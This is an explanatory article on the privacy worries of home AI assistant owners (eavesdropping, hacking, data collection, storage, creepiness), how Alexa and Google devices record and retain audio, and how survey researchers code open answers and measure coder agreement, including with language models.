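# Privacy concerns of home AI assistant users: the main types, how researchers derive them and how common each is

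## What home AI assistants hear, send and keep

A home AI assistant is a voice-activated device, usually a smart speaker, that answers spoken requests through a company's servers. Amazon sells the Echo line, whose assistant is Alexa, and Google sells Google Home and Nest speakers and displays. Owners use them to play music, set timers, check the weather or switch off the lights. Hands-free use requires a live microphone in a room such as the kitchen or bedroom. Since the late 2010s, researchers have asked owners and people who refuse to buy a device how they feel about that microphone.

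In such studies, a privacy concern is a worry that a person expresses, whether or not the feared event is likely. Five concerns recur. The hacking concern is that an outsider will break into the device, the account or the stored data. The data collection concern is about what personal information the company gathers and how it uses that information. The eavesdropping concern is that the device listens to or records talk not meant for it. The storage concern is about where the company keeps recordings, for how long, and whether the owner can delete them. Creepiness is unease about the device that the person does not tie to a specific harm.

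### The path of a spoken request

While an Amazon Echo is on standby, its microphone is on, and software inside the device compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of a wake word. Owners can choose "Alexa", "Echo", "Computer" or a few others. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device by default neither stores nor sends audio until it detects the wake word or somebody presses a button. Google describes the same arrangement for its speakers, which wait for "Hey Google".

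The worry about eavesdropping starts with a microphone that is on all day and a company's assurance that nothing leaves the house. The disagreement over whether to call this "always listening" is partly about wording. *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2026) uses the phrase for the design itself, while Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, says in HEC Media's *How Alexa is listening* that the devices "are not actively listening to their user". Both descriptions fit a device whose microphone picks up everything but which transmits only after it matches a sound to its wake word.

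When the Echo detects its wake word, it turns on a blue light and starts recording. The audio it sends to Amazon's servers includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word, so the device must always hold a brief stretch of recent sound in memory.

A home assistant can start recording when nobody meant to address it. This is called an accidental activation, or a "false wake" in Amazon's terminology. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* lists the name "Alex" and somebody saying "Alexa" on television as typical causes. Amazon's servers check the audio for the wake word a second time, with more computing power than the speaker has, and they stop processing and end the stream if the word isn't there. This shortens accidental recordings, but some household sound has already left the home by the time the servers check it. Owners can find these recordings in their account history and delete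 them. Google also acknowledges accidental activations, and Android Authority reported on an update that Google says filters out more of them.

Assistants can also pick up unintended talk after a deliberate request. In Amazon's Follow Up Mode, the device keeps listening after it replies so that the user can ask another question without the wake word. Amazon's example of what can go wrong is a person who asks Alexa a question and then starts speaking to someone else in the room. Amazon turns this mode on when an owner joins Alexa+, the new version of its assistant, and leaves it on if the owner later quits Alexa+. Google's conversational mode, Gemini Live, also keeps the microphone active until there is a short silence, and Google asks owners to make sure that others in the home know this.

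When a spoken request reaches the company's servers, they turn the recording into a text transcript, work out what the person wants and send back a reply. Concerns about data collection apply to this step because the company can use more than the request itself. Amazon links requests to the customer's account and may draw on past orders, music and earlier conversations. If someone mentions liking Thai food, for example, Alexa may use that when they next want a restaurant. Outside developers of add-on services, which Amazon calls skills, may receive the content of a request, including a transcript, but not the recording. Someone who orders paper towels by voice may later get advertisements for cleaning products, unless they have turned off interest-based advertising. Amazon also trains its machine learning models on customers' interactions.

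After the assistant replies, the servers keep or delete the recording and transcript, depending on the settings. Users' concerns about storage arise at this stage.

Hacking could happen at several points on the path, because an intruder could target the speaker, the company's servers or the owner's account. An attack on the account is probably the easiest to picture, since anyone who got in could play the owner's recordings from the history page. Creepiness is even harder to tie to one point. Owners can feel it when a light comes on unprompted, when a reply draws on something they had forgotten telling the device, or simply because the device is there.

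### Retention and deletion in late 2026

The two companies give owners different choices about what happens to a finished request. The Google settings described here are for Gemini for Home, which is replacing Google Assistant on Google's speakers.

| | Alexa, according to Amazon | Gemini for Home, according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings | Amazon saves them unless the owner chooses otherwise | Google saves them only if the owner has turned on a separate audio setting |
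| Automatic deletion | After 3 or 18 months, if the owner selects it | After 18 months by default; the owner can choose 3 months, 36 months or never |
| If the owner turns saving off | Recordings go after processing; transcripts stay for 30 days after the last exchange in a chat | Activity stays in the account for up to 24 hours |
| Human review | People check an "extremely small sample" of interactions | Reviewers may read interactions, but hear recordings only if the user separately consents |

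Amazon keeps transcripts of what people say to Alexa for a month, unless the owner deletes them sooner, even if the owner has chosen not to save recordings. Owners can easily miss this. When Google's Home History setting is on, Google keeps a user's queries. It uses them to improve its services, which includes training generative AI models, according to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. Google does not use conversations with Gemini for Home to show advertisements, but under the older Assistant, the text of what people said could influence the advertisements they saw. An owner's answer to a question about data collection may therefore depend on which assistant the household had at the time.

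Deleting also has limits. After an owner deletes a request, Amazon may still keep records of what Alexa did in response, products the owner searched for and information the owner gave during the interaction. A skill's developer may keep whatever the skill received. Amazon may also keep using systems it has already trained on the deleted data.

Owners cannot always tell whether a privacy setting has worked. In September and October 2025, De Clark and colleagues set up an Echo Dot, a Google Home Mini and Apple's Siri on a laptop, each with a new account. Three evaluators scored the privacy controls on seven usability criteria and checked each product against ten principles of Canadian privacy law, giving 0, 1 or 2 points per item. Google Home scored highest for usability and Siri for legal compliance. Alexa's controls were easier to navigate, but Amazon was less transparent about how long it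 keeps data. The ranking is weak evidence because the scale was coarse and several scores were near the top of it. A more important finding for users worried about storage is that some changes to privacy settings on Alexa and Siri took effect late or without visible confirmation.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Until March 2025, some Echo owners could keep most of their commands off Amazon's servers by turning on "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that made the device process the audio itself. The Washington Times (2025) listed the three models that offered it: the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. Even with the setting on, audio went to the cloud when the owner made a call, sent a message or taught Alexa to recognise a voice, according to a passage quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*.

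On March 14, 2025, Amazon told owners who had this setting on by email that it would end on March 28. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* quotes the company's explanation that its new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". Amazon moved these owners to the setting under which it deletes recordings after processing them. As a result, Alexa could no longer tell household members apart by voice. The Conversation (2025) counted this loss of personalisation as a second privacy feature withdrawn, alongside local processing.

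Amazon has kept a limited form of local control, but owners can no longer choose to keep their recordings out of the cloud. An Echo that loses its internet connection can still switch certain lights and plugs on request, but it sends the recording to the cloud once the connection returns. An owner who wants no audio to leave the house can press the button that cuts power to the microphones, but the device then no longer works as a voice assistant. The remaining settings control what Amazon does with audio after receiving it.

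The change came as both companies were rebuilding their assistants on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Amazon began a limited release of Alexa+ in 2025 and opened it to everyone in Canada in June 2026 (Quintet, 2026, *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed*). By October, it was free for all Amazon Prime members (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Google is introducing Gemini for Home gradually. It works with every Google Home and Nest speaker and display released since 2016 (Google, *Gemini for Home voice assistant*), so a household can get a very different assistant without buying anything.

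EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* describes Prime members whose devices switched to Alexa+ without their asking, after a brief notice. Some complained that the voice had changed, that the device replied to things they had not asked, and that they felt monitored. These are press reports without counts, so they cannot show how common the reaction was, but they do show an old worry recurring with a new product. Amazon (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of customers use the new Alexa and talk to it two to three times more than before, so there is also more speech for people to worry about.

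The newest devices also capture images. On October 28, 2026, Amazon began selling an Echo Studio speaker with a 13-megapixel camera for $249.99. The owner can hold up a board game and have Alexa explain the rules, or check on the room from a phone while away. Kerns (2026), in *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera*, found the suggested uses contrived and pointed out that the best spot for a speaker may give a camera a poor view. Popa (2026), in *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see*, reported that one button turns off the microphones and camera, that an indicator shows when images go to the cloud, and that a version without a camera remains on sale for $219.99.

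Cameras are not entirely new to home assistants, since Echo devices with screens already had them. But researchers have defined eavesdropping as a worry about speech, and studies of voice assistants from 2018 to 2021 cannot show how many owners of a speaker with a camera would report a similar worry about images.

### Concern and risk

A survey of worries measures how many people voice each one. Risk depends on how likely the feared event is and how much harm it would do. Estimating it takes other methods, such as playing television dialogue to a speaker and counting accidental activations, or going through court records. An owner may fear round-the-clock recording that does not take place, or report no worries without knowing that transcripts can outlast recordings.

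WashU, the university where Iqbal teaches, gives the example of someone who asks Alexa for a Rolling Stones song and later sees an advertisement for a Rolling Stones poster on Instagram. They may feel that the speaker is spying on them. They are probably wrong that it listens constantly, and ordinary targeted advertising is the likelier explanation. But Iqbal has studied how Amazon infers people's interests from what they ask their speakers and uses those interests to target advertisements, so it is reasonable to suspect that requests to a speaker can affect the advertisements a person sees. A researcher counting concerns would record the worry whether or not it was accurate.

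Iqbal thinks many concerns would vanish if companies were clearer about what they do with recordings. He also says of users and their lost privacy that "when they are reminded, they are shocked". This is an expert's impression, not a survey result, but if it is right, the number of people who report a worry will depend partly on whether the researcher's question reminded them of it.

People's behaviour can be an unreliable guide to how worried they are. De Clark and colleagues cite research on this "privacy paradox", in which young people in particular express concern but take few steps to protect themselves. By Amazon's account, only a very small minority of its English-speaking customers had used the setting it withdrew in March 2025. That is poor evidence that few owners were concerned, because the setting existed on just three models and owners had to know about it and turn it on.

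## How open-ended answers are sorted into categories by independent coders

When respondents answer an open-ended question in their own words, instead of ticking worries on a list, the researchers decide which category each answer belongs in. A reader, called a coder, might have to decide whether "I don't like that it hears everything" counts as a worry about eavesdropping. The label the coder gives the answer is called a code. Careful studies use at least two coders who work separately, since one coder's habits could affect the results without anyone noticing.

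### Wording the question

People who are asked "What privacy concerns do you have about your speaker?" can tell that privacy is the topic and that the researcher expects concerns, so they probably report too many. "Is there anything you dislike about your speaker?" is less leading, but it probably produces too few privacy concerns, because some people who do worry about recordings will write about the sound quality instead.

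Researchers commonly compromise by not mentioning privacy at first, which keeps the topic from attracting unusually worried volunteers. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, advertised a study "about smart speakers" and did not mention privacy directly until the end of the survey. Chhetri and Motti (2022), in *Privacy Concerns about Smart Home Devices*, called theirs "Smart Home Survey" and kept the word "privacy" out of the first half. But both surveys eventually asked about privacy concerns, which reminded respondents of the subject just before they answered.

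The layout of the answer box also affects how easy answers are to code. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used data from a German panel that asked members for their three most important reasons for taking part, each on its own line. Most lines contained a single reason, which made them easy to code. However, someone with only one reason may feel obliged to think of two more.

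### Drafting the codes

Researchers read a sample of the answers and draft a list of codes. They can derive the codes from the answers (inductive coding) or take them from theory or earlier studies (deductive coding). *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions given to people coding inductively. The coders skim all the answers, then label each one with short phrases, creating a new code only when no existing one fits. Afterwards they group the codes into themes. In one example, a doctoral student asks for lower tuition fees and more scholarships, especially for people from poorer backgrounds. That answer gets three codes, which might later go into a theme called "Financial Accessibility".

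Codes drawn from the answers fit those answers well, but they make studies hard to compare. Two teams can read similar answers and create different codes, so a concern that seems to be missing from one study may be there under another name. Codes drawn from theory make comparison easier but can miss some concerns. For instance, a set based on data protection law would cover storage but probably not "it creeps me out".

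Codes can also be narrow or broad. A 2018 survey of 51 students had seven categories of concern, while Chhetri and Motti used 17 codes for 91 respondents and grouped the codes into three themes. One of their codes, "recording audio/video", applied to 20 people (22%), and another, "listening to private conversations", applied to three (3%). The share who worried about eavesdropping could therefore be correctly reported as 3% or, if the two codes are combined and nobody mentioned both, as 25%.

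Narrow codes are safer at this stage because researchers can merge them later but can't split a broad code without rereading all the answers. However, many narrow codes end up containing very few answers. Five of Chhetri and Motti's 17 codes applied to only one person each. Their broad themes, by contrast, can combine distinct concerns. For example, "data protection" covers both hacking and the company's own misuse of data, though an owner could easily trust Amazon and still fear hackers.

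Researchers must also decide whether an answer can have more than one code. Suppose a user writes, "It's always listening, and who knows who could hack it." If the rules allow only one code, the coder has to choose between eavesdropping and hacking, perhaps by taking whichever comes first. The percentages then add up to 100, but one of the user's two worries isn't counted. Allowing several codes keeps both worries, but the percentages then add up to more than 100 and agreement between coders is harder to measure.

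### Writing the codebook

The codebook is the list of codes with a definition for each, examples, and rules for borderline answers. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, recommend counterexamples as well, and note that a codebook typically goes through several rounds of trial coding and revision. Three entries for home assistants might look like this, with invented answers:

| Code | Use it when the answer | Do not use it when the answer | Example |
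|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | mentions the device hearing or recording talk not meant for it | is only about how long the company keeps recordings | "It hears us arguing in the kitchen" |
| Data collection | is about what the company gathers or does with it | is about an outsider stealing the information | "They use it to sell me things" |
| Creepiness | expresses unease and names no harm | gives a reason that fits another code | "It just weirds me out" |

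Under the last rule, the answer "it's creepy that it's always listening" gets only the eavesdropping code. Without that rule, coders would disagree about how to code it. Another team could reasonably assign both the eavesdropping and creepiness codes, and would then count more creepiness concerns in the same answers.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured how much a clearer codebook can improve agreement between coders. They separately coded 100 political texts for one concept, an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was low, about 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then sharpened the definitions, spelled out what to include and exclude, and added guidance for mixed cases. When they coded the same texts again, agreement rose to 0.64. Having seen the texts before may have helped them, but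 most recent language models also came closer to the human coders with the new codebook, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

A codebook can also be too mechanical. If two coders were told to apply "eavesdropping" to every answer containing the word "listen", they would agree perfectly but would mislabel an answer from someone who only mentions listening to the radio on the device.

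### Coding separately

Each coder now labels the answers without seeing the other's work. According to Virginia Tech's course page *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, an agreement score is meaningful only for answers that the coders labelled before discussing them. If a team writes its codebook by discussing disagreements over one set of answers, it needs a new set to measure agreement.

Having both coders read every answer is more thorough, and Malkin and colleagues did this. With thousands of answers it takes a long time, so some teams test agreement on a subset and then divide the rest. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) did this in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, where they sorted 650 conference papers by whether the papers used qualitative methods. Two of the three agreed on all of the first 30 papers, had minor disagreements on the next 70, and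 split the remainder. After the split, only one person judges each paper, so a coder's drift from the codebook may go unnoticed.

### Cohen's kappa, worked on 50 answers

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of answers on which the coders made the same decision. Its weakness is that two people labelling at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

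Suppose coders A and B read 50 invented answers and decide for each whether "eavesdropping" applies.

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| A: no | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The two coders both say yes to 12 answers and both say no to 30, so observed agreement is 42/50 = 0.84. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each coder gave the same number of yeses but assigned them at random. A says yes to 34% of answers and B to 30%, so both would say yes to 0.34 × 0.30 = 0.102 of them and no to 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.462. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.564.

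kappa = (0.84 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564) = 0.276 / 0.436 = 0.63

A score of 0.63 means that the coders' agreement is 63% of the way from chance to perfect. Whether that is good enough depends on which scale the researchers use. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but McDonald and colleagues point out that Landis and Koch called their own divisions "clearly arbitrary". Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, set stricter limits for a related measure: 0.800 for firm conclusions and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative ones. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies these limits and labels everything below 0.67 unreliable, which would include a score of 0.63.

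Kappa can be low for a rare code even when the coders agree on almost every answer. Suppose the same two coders check 50 answers for the code "creepy". Both apply it to one answer, A alone applies it to another, B alone applies it to a third, and neither applies it to the other 47. Observed agreement is 48/50 = 0.96. Each coder applied the code to 4% of answers, so chance agreement is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.923. Kappa is therefore 0.037 / 0.077 = 0.48, which is lower than in the previous example even though the coders agree on far more answers.

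Researchers call this the kappa paradox, though the low score reflects a real problem. Almost all the agreement is about answers that plainly have nothing to do with creepiness. Of the three answers that at least one coder found creepy, they agreed on one. With so few cases, the score is also very unstable. Kappa would be 0.79 if B had also said yes to the answer that only A marked, and slightly below zero if B had said no to the one they both marked. This also happens in real studies. In four of the 14 coding tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and the coders agreed on over 85% of decisions but had a kappa below 0.45.

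For rare codes, some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, a measure that calculates chance agreement differently. It gives 0.96 for the "creepy" example, but two coders who each marked two of the 50 answers at random would score about 0.92 on average. Menzner and Leidner treat such measures as answers to different questions and warn researchers against picking whichever gives the best result. They recommend reporting how common each code is, how often coders agree that it is present and how often they agree that it is absent. For a worry that only a handful of people mention, these figures are probably more useful than any single coefficient.

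### Answers with more than one code

The usual form of Cohen's kappa requires each answer to go into exactly one category. Suppose coder A gives an answer the codes "eavesdropping" and "storage", and coder B gives it only "eavesdropping". Treating each combination of codes as its own category would make this a complete disagreement, even though both coders chose "eavesdropping". It would also turn a codebook of five codes into 32 categories, most of them empty.

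The simplest solution is to ask a yes/no question about each code, as in the examples above, and calculate a kappa for each. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) splits its data this way but pools all the decisions into one score. It cautions that decisions about the same item are not independent, which makes the pooled score's margin of error hard to trust. For example, if one coder chooses "storage" and another chooses "eavesdropping" for the same answer, their single difference of opinion counts as two disagreements.

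*On assessing interrater agreement for multiple attribute responses* (Kupper and Hafner, 1989) compares the two coders' sets of codes directly. It defines chance agreement as the overlap expected if each coder had drawn the same number of codes at random from the codebook. With five codes available, a coder who uses two and a coder who uses one would share 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.4 codes on average. In the example they share one, which is better than chance. Malkin and colleagues chose this measure because they allowed several labels per response, and their scores averaged 0.795. Malkin's program for calculating it, *Kupper-Hafner inter-rater agreement calculation library* (nmalkin, 2017), lets users include codes that neither coder used. With ten codes available, the expected overlap falls to 0.2, so the same choices receive a higher agreement score.

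Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of coders and tolerates missing labels. With two coders and a single yes/no code, it is close to kappa, at 0.64 and 0.48 for the two worked examples. When answers can have several codes, researchers choose how to measure the difference between two sets of codes. Hamming distance is the share of all available codes on which the coders differ. If five codes are available, and one coder applies one code while the other applies that code and a second, they differ on one of five, or 0.2. Jaccard distance ignores codes that neither coder used, so the same coders differ on one of two, or 0.5. MASI builds on Jaccard and gives a smaller distance when one set contains the other than when the sets overlap but each has a code the other lacks.

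How to measure agreement depends on whether leaving a code out is informative. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. Viewers may disagree about which animal it shows, but they will all agree that there is no horse. Adding more absent animals to the list raises raw Hamming agreement without making anyone more reliable. Alpha cancels out codes that nobody uses, but it can't make a rarely used code easier to judge.

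Published scores can also be hard to interpret. *Credibility Matters* (2026) reports that two people coding interviews with 36 possible themes reached 82% agreement and an alpha of 0.78, calculated on whether each theme was present. The two figures can't describe the same yes/no decisions. The disagreement expected by chance on such decisions is at most about one half, so with 18% disagreement, alpha could not exceed roughly 0.64. The percentage may count something else. Readers need to know which decisions a score covers before they compare it with another.

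### Settling disagreements and counting

The coders then reconcile their two sets of labels. Malkin and colleagues talked until they agreed, as did Chhetri and Motti. In the German survey, a more senior expert decided the cases that two coders could not resolve. Discussion can reveal a coding mistake or a gap in the codebook, but it can also favour the more stubborn coder. Using an expert is quicker, but it leaves one person to categorise the hardest answers.

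How coders resolve disagreements can change the results considerably. In the worked example, the coders agreed that 12 answers were about eavesdropping and disagreed on eight. The study would report 24% if they ended up counting none of those eight, and 40% if they counted them all. A reader who sees only a final figure of 32% cannot tell that the range was so wide. Nakamura and colleagues propose publishing such a range for texts that remain ambiguous, calculated by counting all of them as no and then all of them as yes. They leave researchers to judge which texts are ambiguous, since some disagreements are simply mistakes.

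Finally, the researchers count the answers in each category and choose a base, the group from which they calculate percentages. Suppose the coders settle on 16 eavesdropping answers, and ten of the 50 respondents wrote "no concerns". The share is 32% of all respondents but 40% of those with a concern. Chhetri and Motti give percentages of respondents for each code but percentages of all codes for each theme, so their 34% for data collection does not mean that 34% of respondents had that worry. Researchers also need a rule for blank answers. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) excludes them from the base but keeps people who typed "NA", so two students with equally little to say can be counted differently.

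### Whether qualitative studies need an agreement statistic

Many researchers never calculate a statistic for agreement between coders. McDonald and colleagues examined papers published from 2016 to 2018 at two leading conferences on how people use technology. Of the 251 qualitative papers that described their analysis, 139 (55%) said the researchers had reached some form of agreement, but only 32 (13%) reported a statistic, and six of those gave a plain percentage. Two of the 15 papers that used free-response surveys reported a statistic.

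One argument against measuring agreement between coders is that codes are sometimes only a step towards the findings. In grounded theory, a method that builds explanations through repeated rounds of coding and data collection, codes are a temporary aid to thinking, so an agreement score would not test the resulting explanation. An ethnographer who has spent years in a community may also understand her notes in a way that no second coder could. McDonald and colleagues add that requiring agreement can obscure unusual perspectives, which matters most in research about people whom standard categories already overlook. A difference in how two readers understand an interview may also be their most interesting finding.

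The case for reporting a statistic on agreement between coders is strongest when findings depend on frequencies. McDonald and colleagues see "a strong argument" for one in that situation, and think it may also help when researchers compare topics, for example by saying that one was three times as common as another. The statistic also guards against researchers finding what they hoped to find and makes a codebook easier for others to reuse.

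On this reasoning, a survey that reports what percentage of owners fear hacking should also report how well its coders agreed, preferably for each code, but an interview study that explores how a couple argue over a speaker in the bedroom need not. The name a team gives its method is a poor guide to whether it should report agreement. Malkin and colleagues said they followed standard practice for grounded theory, which rarely calls for an agreement statistic, but they were right to include one because they reported counts.

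Sensible people will disagree about some yes/no coding decisions, such as whether "it knows too much about us" expresses a worry about eavesdropping. McDonald and colleagues are therefore less convincing when they suggest that yes/no coding probably needs only one coder. Their example was checking whether a paper mentioned a particular method, which takes little interpretation.

In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) examined 919 publications that cite the 2019 paper and still found the same tension between interpreting and measuring. They criticise "pseudo-quantitative coding practices" and want researchers to explain how they arrived at their understanding. That is reasonable to ask of interview research, but researchers who report percentages still need to check the coding behind them.

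### Language models as coders

Reading thousands of answers twice is slow, so researchers now test whether large language models can do some of the work. Von der Heyde and colleagues gave three models 5,072 of the German answers about survey participation and a list of 22 categories. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a model and two people applied one yes/no code to 200 answers. Bergmann and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the harder task of drafting its own codes for 903 answers from doctoral students. Nakamura and colleagues made the broadest comparison with human coders, running 13 models on 14 political science tasks with 100 texts each, though the texts were not survey answers.

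| Test | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| von der Heyde and colleagues, models without extra training | kappa 0.91 | kappa 0.47 to 0.76 |
| von der Heyde and colleagues, GPT-4o after training on 4,048 coded answers | kappa 0.91 | kappa 0.94 |
| *The As-If Machine*, all 200 answers | kappa 0.83 | kappa 0.91 and 0.80 |
| *The As-If Machine*, 100 answers drawn at random | kappa 0.80 | kappa 0.71 and 0.66 |
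| Bergmann and colleagues, codes drafted from scratch | not measured | Adjusted Rand Index 0.61 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, the seven tasks on which people agreed more | alpha 0.61 | alpha 0.47 to 0.64, without the oldest model |

The German results come from models that are now two years old, so the low end of their range is weak evidence of what a current model can do, but the type of error they made is still worth checking for. When GPT-4o had only the category names, it put only five of the 255 answers that people had coded as "other" into that category. It spread most of the rest among specific reasons, such as wanting to help society or to express an opinion. A model that did this with privacy answers might code vague unease as a specific worry, which would move answers from the creepiness category to categories such as data collection. Training on human-coded answers largely fixed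 the problem, but people had to code those answers first.

In *The As-If Machine*, the model agreed most with the person who had adapted the codebook into its instructions, which may mean that its coding reflects that person's interpretation of the codebook. The lower scores on the random answers are hard to interpret because each person or model applied the code to only 9 to 13 of them, and the margins of error are wide.

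Bergmann and colleagues measured agreement with the Adjusted Rand Index, which is based on whether two coders group the same pairs of answers together. It is 0 for random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. Scores averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.35, for a question about students' finances, to 0.85, for a catch-all question at the end. Only one person coded each question, so it is unknown whether two people would have agreed more closely.

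Nakamura and colleagues found that the same texts are hard for both models and people to code. On the tasks where the three human coders agreed more, the models matched a given coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed with each other, and on 66% when they did not. The coders had no training or practice round, so a well-prepared team would probably have set a higher standard. Still, a model's disagreement with a person is often a sign that the text or the codebook is unclear.

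Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between human coders, because models trained on similar text could easily make the same mistake. In the engineering study, three models gave identical sets of codes to 445 of 756 answers (59%), and the researchers accepted these without further review. They acknowledge that this shows the machine coding is consistent, not that people would agree with it.

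None of these tests used answers about home assistants. A team that wanted to code such answers by machine would still need people to label a sample separately, with enough examples of rare worries to test whether the model detects them. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and having people read the answers that the models code differently. The readers can then spend their time on the difficult cases and improve the codebook as they go.

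## A 2018 survey of 51 students and its seven categories of concern

Manikonda, Deotale and Kambhampati (2017) asked 51 undergraduates what worried them about their home assistants and sorted the answers into seven categories. The categories are hacking, data collection, storage, creepiness, respect for the user's privacy, and two kinds of eavesdropping, recording and constant listening. They also analysed online product reviews for the paper, *What's up with Privacy?*, which they presented at a conference on AI and ethics in 2018.

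The survey covered only 51 students, so readers can work out how many students each percentage represents. This is useful because one figure in the paper's introduction is wrong.

### The students and the questionnaire

All the students were at least 18, were studying for a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and had used a home assistant. There were 45 men and six women. The paper's table of participants lists 49 of them (96.1%) as aged 18 to 20, but its text gives 94.2%, which is impossible for a group of 51. All but one had an Amazon Echo at home at the time, so the survey provides almost no evidence about Google's speakers. Most used their device for music (44 students) or for information such as the weather (36). Only 11 used it to control other devices.

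These students don't represent owners in general well. *Ignorance is Bliss?* (Seymour and Such, 2022), which surveyed 1,290 owners in the UK, found that women rated the likelihood and impact of privacy and security breaches higher than men did, by roughly 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Because 88% of the students are men, their answers may understate concern a little. The effect of their technical education is harder to guess, since it could make them more aware of hackers or more confident about keeping them out.

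The questionnaire first asked students about their devices and what interested them about using one. It then asked about their privacy or security concerns and whether they muted the microphone. The researchers next made sure everyone knew that the device is always on and listens for its wake word. They then repeated the questions about concerns and finished by asking how the product could change to respect users' privacy.

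The researchers asked about concerns both before and after telling students about constant listening, but did not report which answers they coded. If they included the later ones, some students who complained about constant listening may have been repeating what they had just read. Asking about "security" as well as privacy could also have made students think of hackers.

Two researchers coded the answers separately and continued until they agreed. They published neither a codebook nor an agreement statistic. They did report a percentage for each category, and McDonald and colleagues thought the case for an agreement statistic was strongest when researchers do this. Seymour and Such also had people write answers in their own words, but they had a second coder apply their codebook to 200 of the answers and reported a kappa of 0.86.

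Campbell, De Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Convenience vs. Control*, also settled disagreements by discussion and used no agreement coefficient. This is easier to defend than in the student survey because they give no percentages. They also printed some of their coding rules, such as that the code for constant listening covers mentions of microphones being "always on" but excludes complaints about accuracy that have no privacy angle. The student survey explains its categories only with names, short descriptions and some sample answers.

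### The number of students in each category

Each of the 51 students accounts for almost two percentage points, so each published percentage matches only one possible count. The table shows these counts with 95% Wilson confidence intervals. Each interval gives the range of shares among all owners that would be reasonably compatible with the result if the students were a random sample of owners.

| Category | Share | Students | 95% interval | Example |
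|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking the device | 16% | 8 | 8 to 28% | "I hope hackers don't have access to my info" |
| Collection of personal information | 16% | 8 | 8 to 28% | "I am more concerned about saying my credit card information" |
| Recording private conversations | 12% | 6 | 6 to 23% | "I do not want it to record my conversations" |
| Listening 24/7 | 10% | 5 | 4 to 21% | "It listens to my life 24/7" |
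| Respecting the user's privacy | 6% | 3 | 2 to 16% | "I value being able to keep my information private" |
| Data storage | 6% | 3 | 2 to 16% | "need to know where my history and private information is stored" |
| Creepy nature | 4% | 2 | 1 to 13% | "Its a bit creepy" |

The counts add up to 35, which is also the number of students who had some privacy concern (68.63% of 51, according to the paper). Each of these students therefore seems to have received exactly one code, even though the researchers allowed them to list several concerns. Some students could have received two codes while others with a concern received none, but the totals would then match only by coincidence. The paper's wording also fits one code per student, since it describes hacking as "the first concern they thought of" for some students and data collection as "a primary privacy concern".

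If each student got only one code, 16% is the share whose first or main concern was hacking. The share who would have said yes to "Do you worry about hackers?" could be much higher. Concern about storage may be the most undercounted, because people who object to being recorded often also worry about where the recordings go.

The other 16 students reported no concern. Excluding them would raise the share concerned about hacking from 16% to 23% and the share concerned about creepiness from 4% to 6%.

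### A misprint in the introduction

The paper's introduction lists the seven categories with their percentages, but gives hacking as 68.63%. In the results section, hacking is 16%, and 68.63% is the share of students with any privacy concern. The results section is almost certainly right, because its figures add up to the number of students with a concern and the other six percentages are the same in both sections. Somebody probably copied 68.63% into the introduction by mistake, since it is the first percentage in that part of the results.

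The copy of Manikonda and colleagues' paper on the conference's website has the same error as the preprint. Anyone who reads only the introduction will think that two-thirds of these students feared hackers, more than four times the real share. They will also think hacking was by far the biggest worry, when it was level with data collection. Somebody compiling figures from several studies could easily repeat the mistake.

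Despite the misprint, the literature review in *Privacy and smart speakers* (2021), a survey of British users, correctly gives the share of Echo users with privacy concerns as roughly two-thirds. It also criticises the research for not starting from a theory of privacy.

### Answers that could belong elsewhere

The paper quotes 15 answers, in whole or in part, and several of them would fit another category at least as well.

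The boundary between "recording private conversations" and "listening 24/7" is the least clear. The coders put "Maybe discussing something private and someone is listening" and "unknown individuals could be listening to my life and that is totally appalling" under recording, though neither answer mentions it. If these two answers moved to "listening 24/7", that category would have seven students and recording would have four, making listening the larger category instead of recording.

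The coders may instead have meant to separate a person overhearing something private from a device that never stops listening. That distinction would be sensible, but they did not apply it consistently, because the second group includes an answer about "someone constantly watching". Combining the two categories avoids this problem and puts eavesdropping, with 11 students (22%), ahead of hacking.

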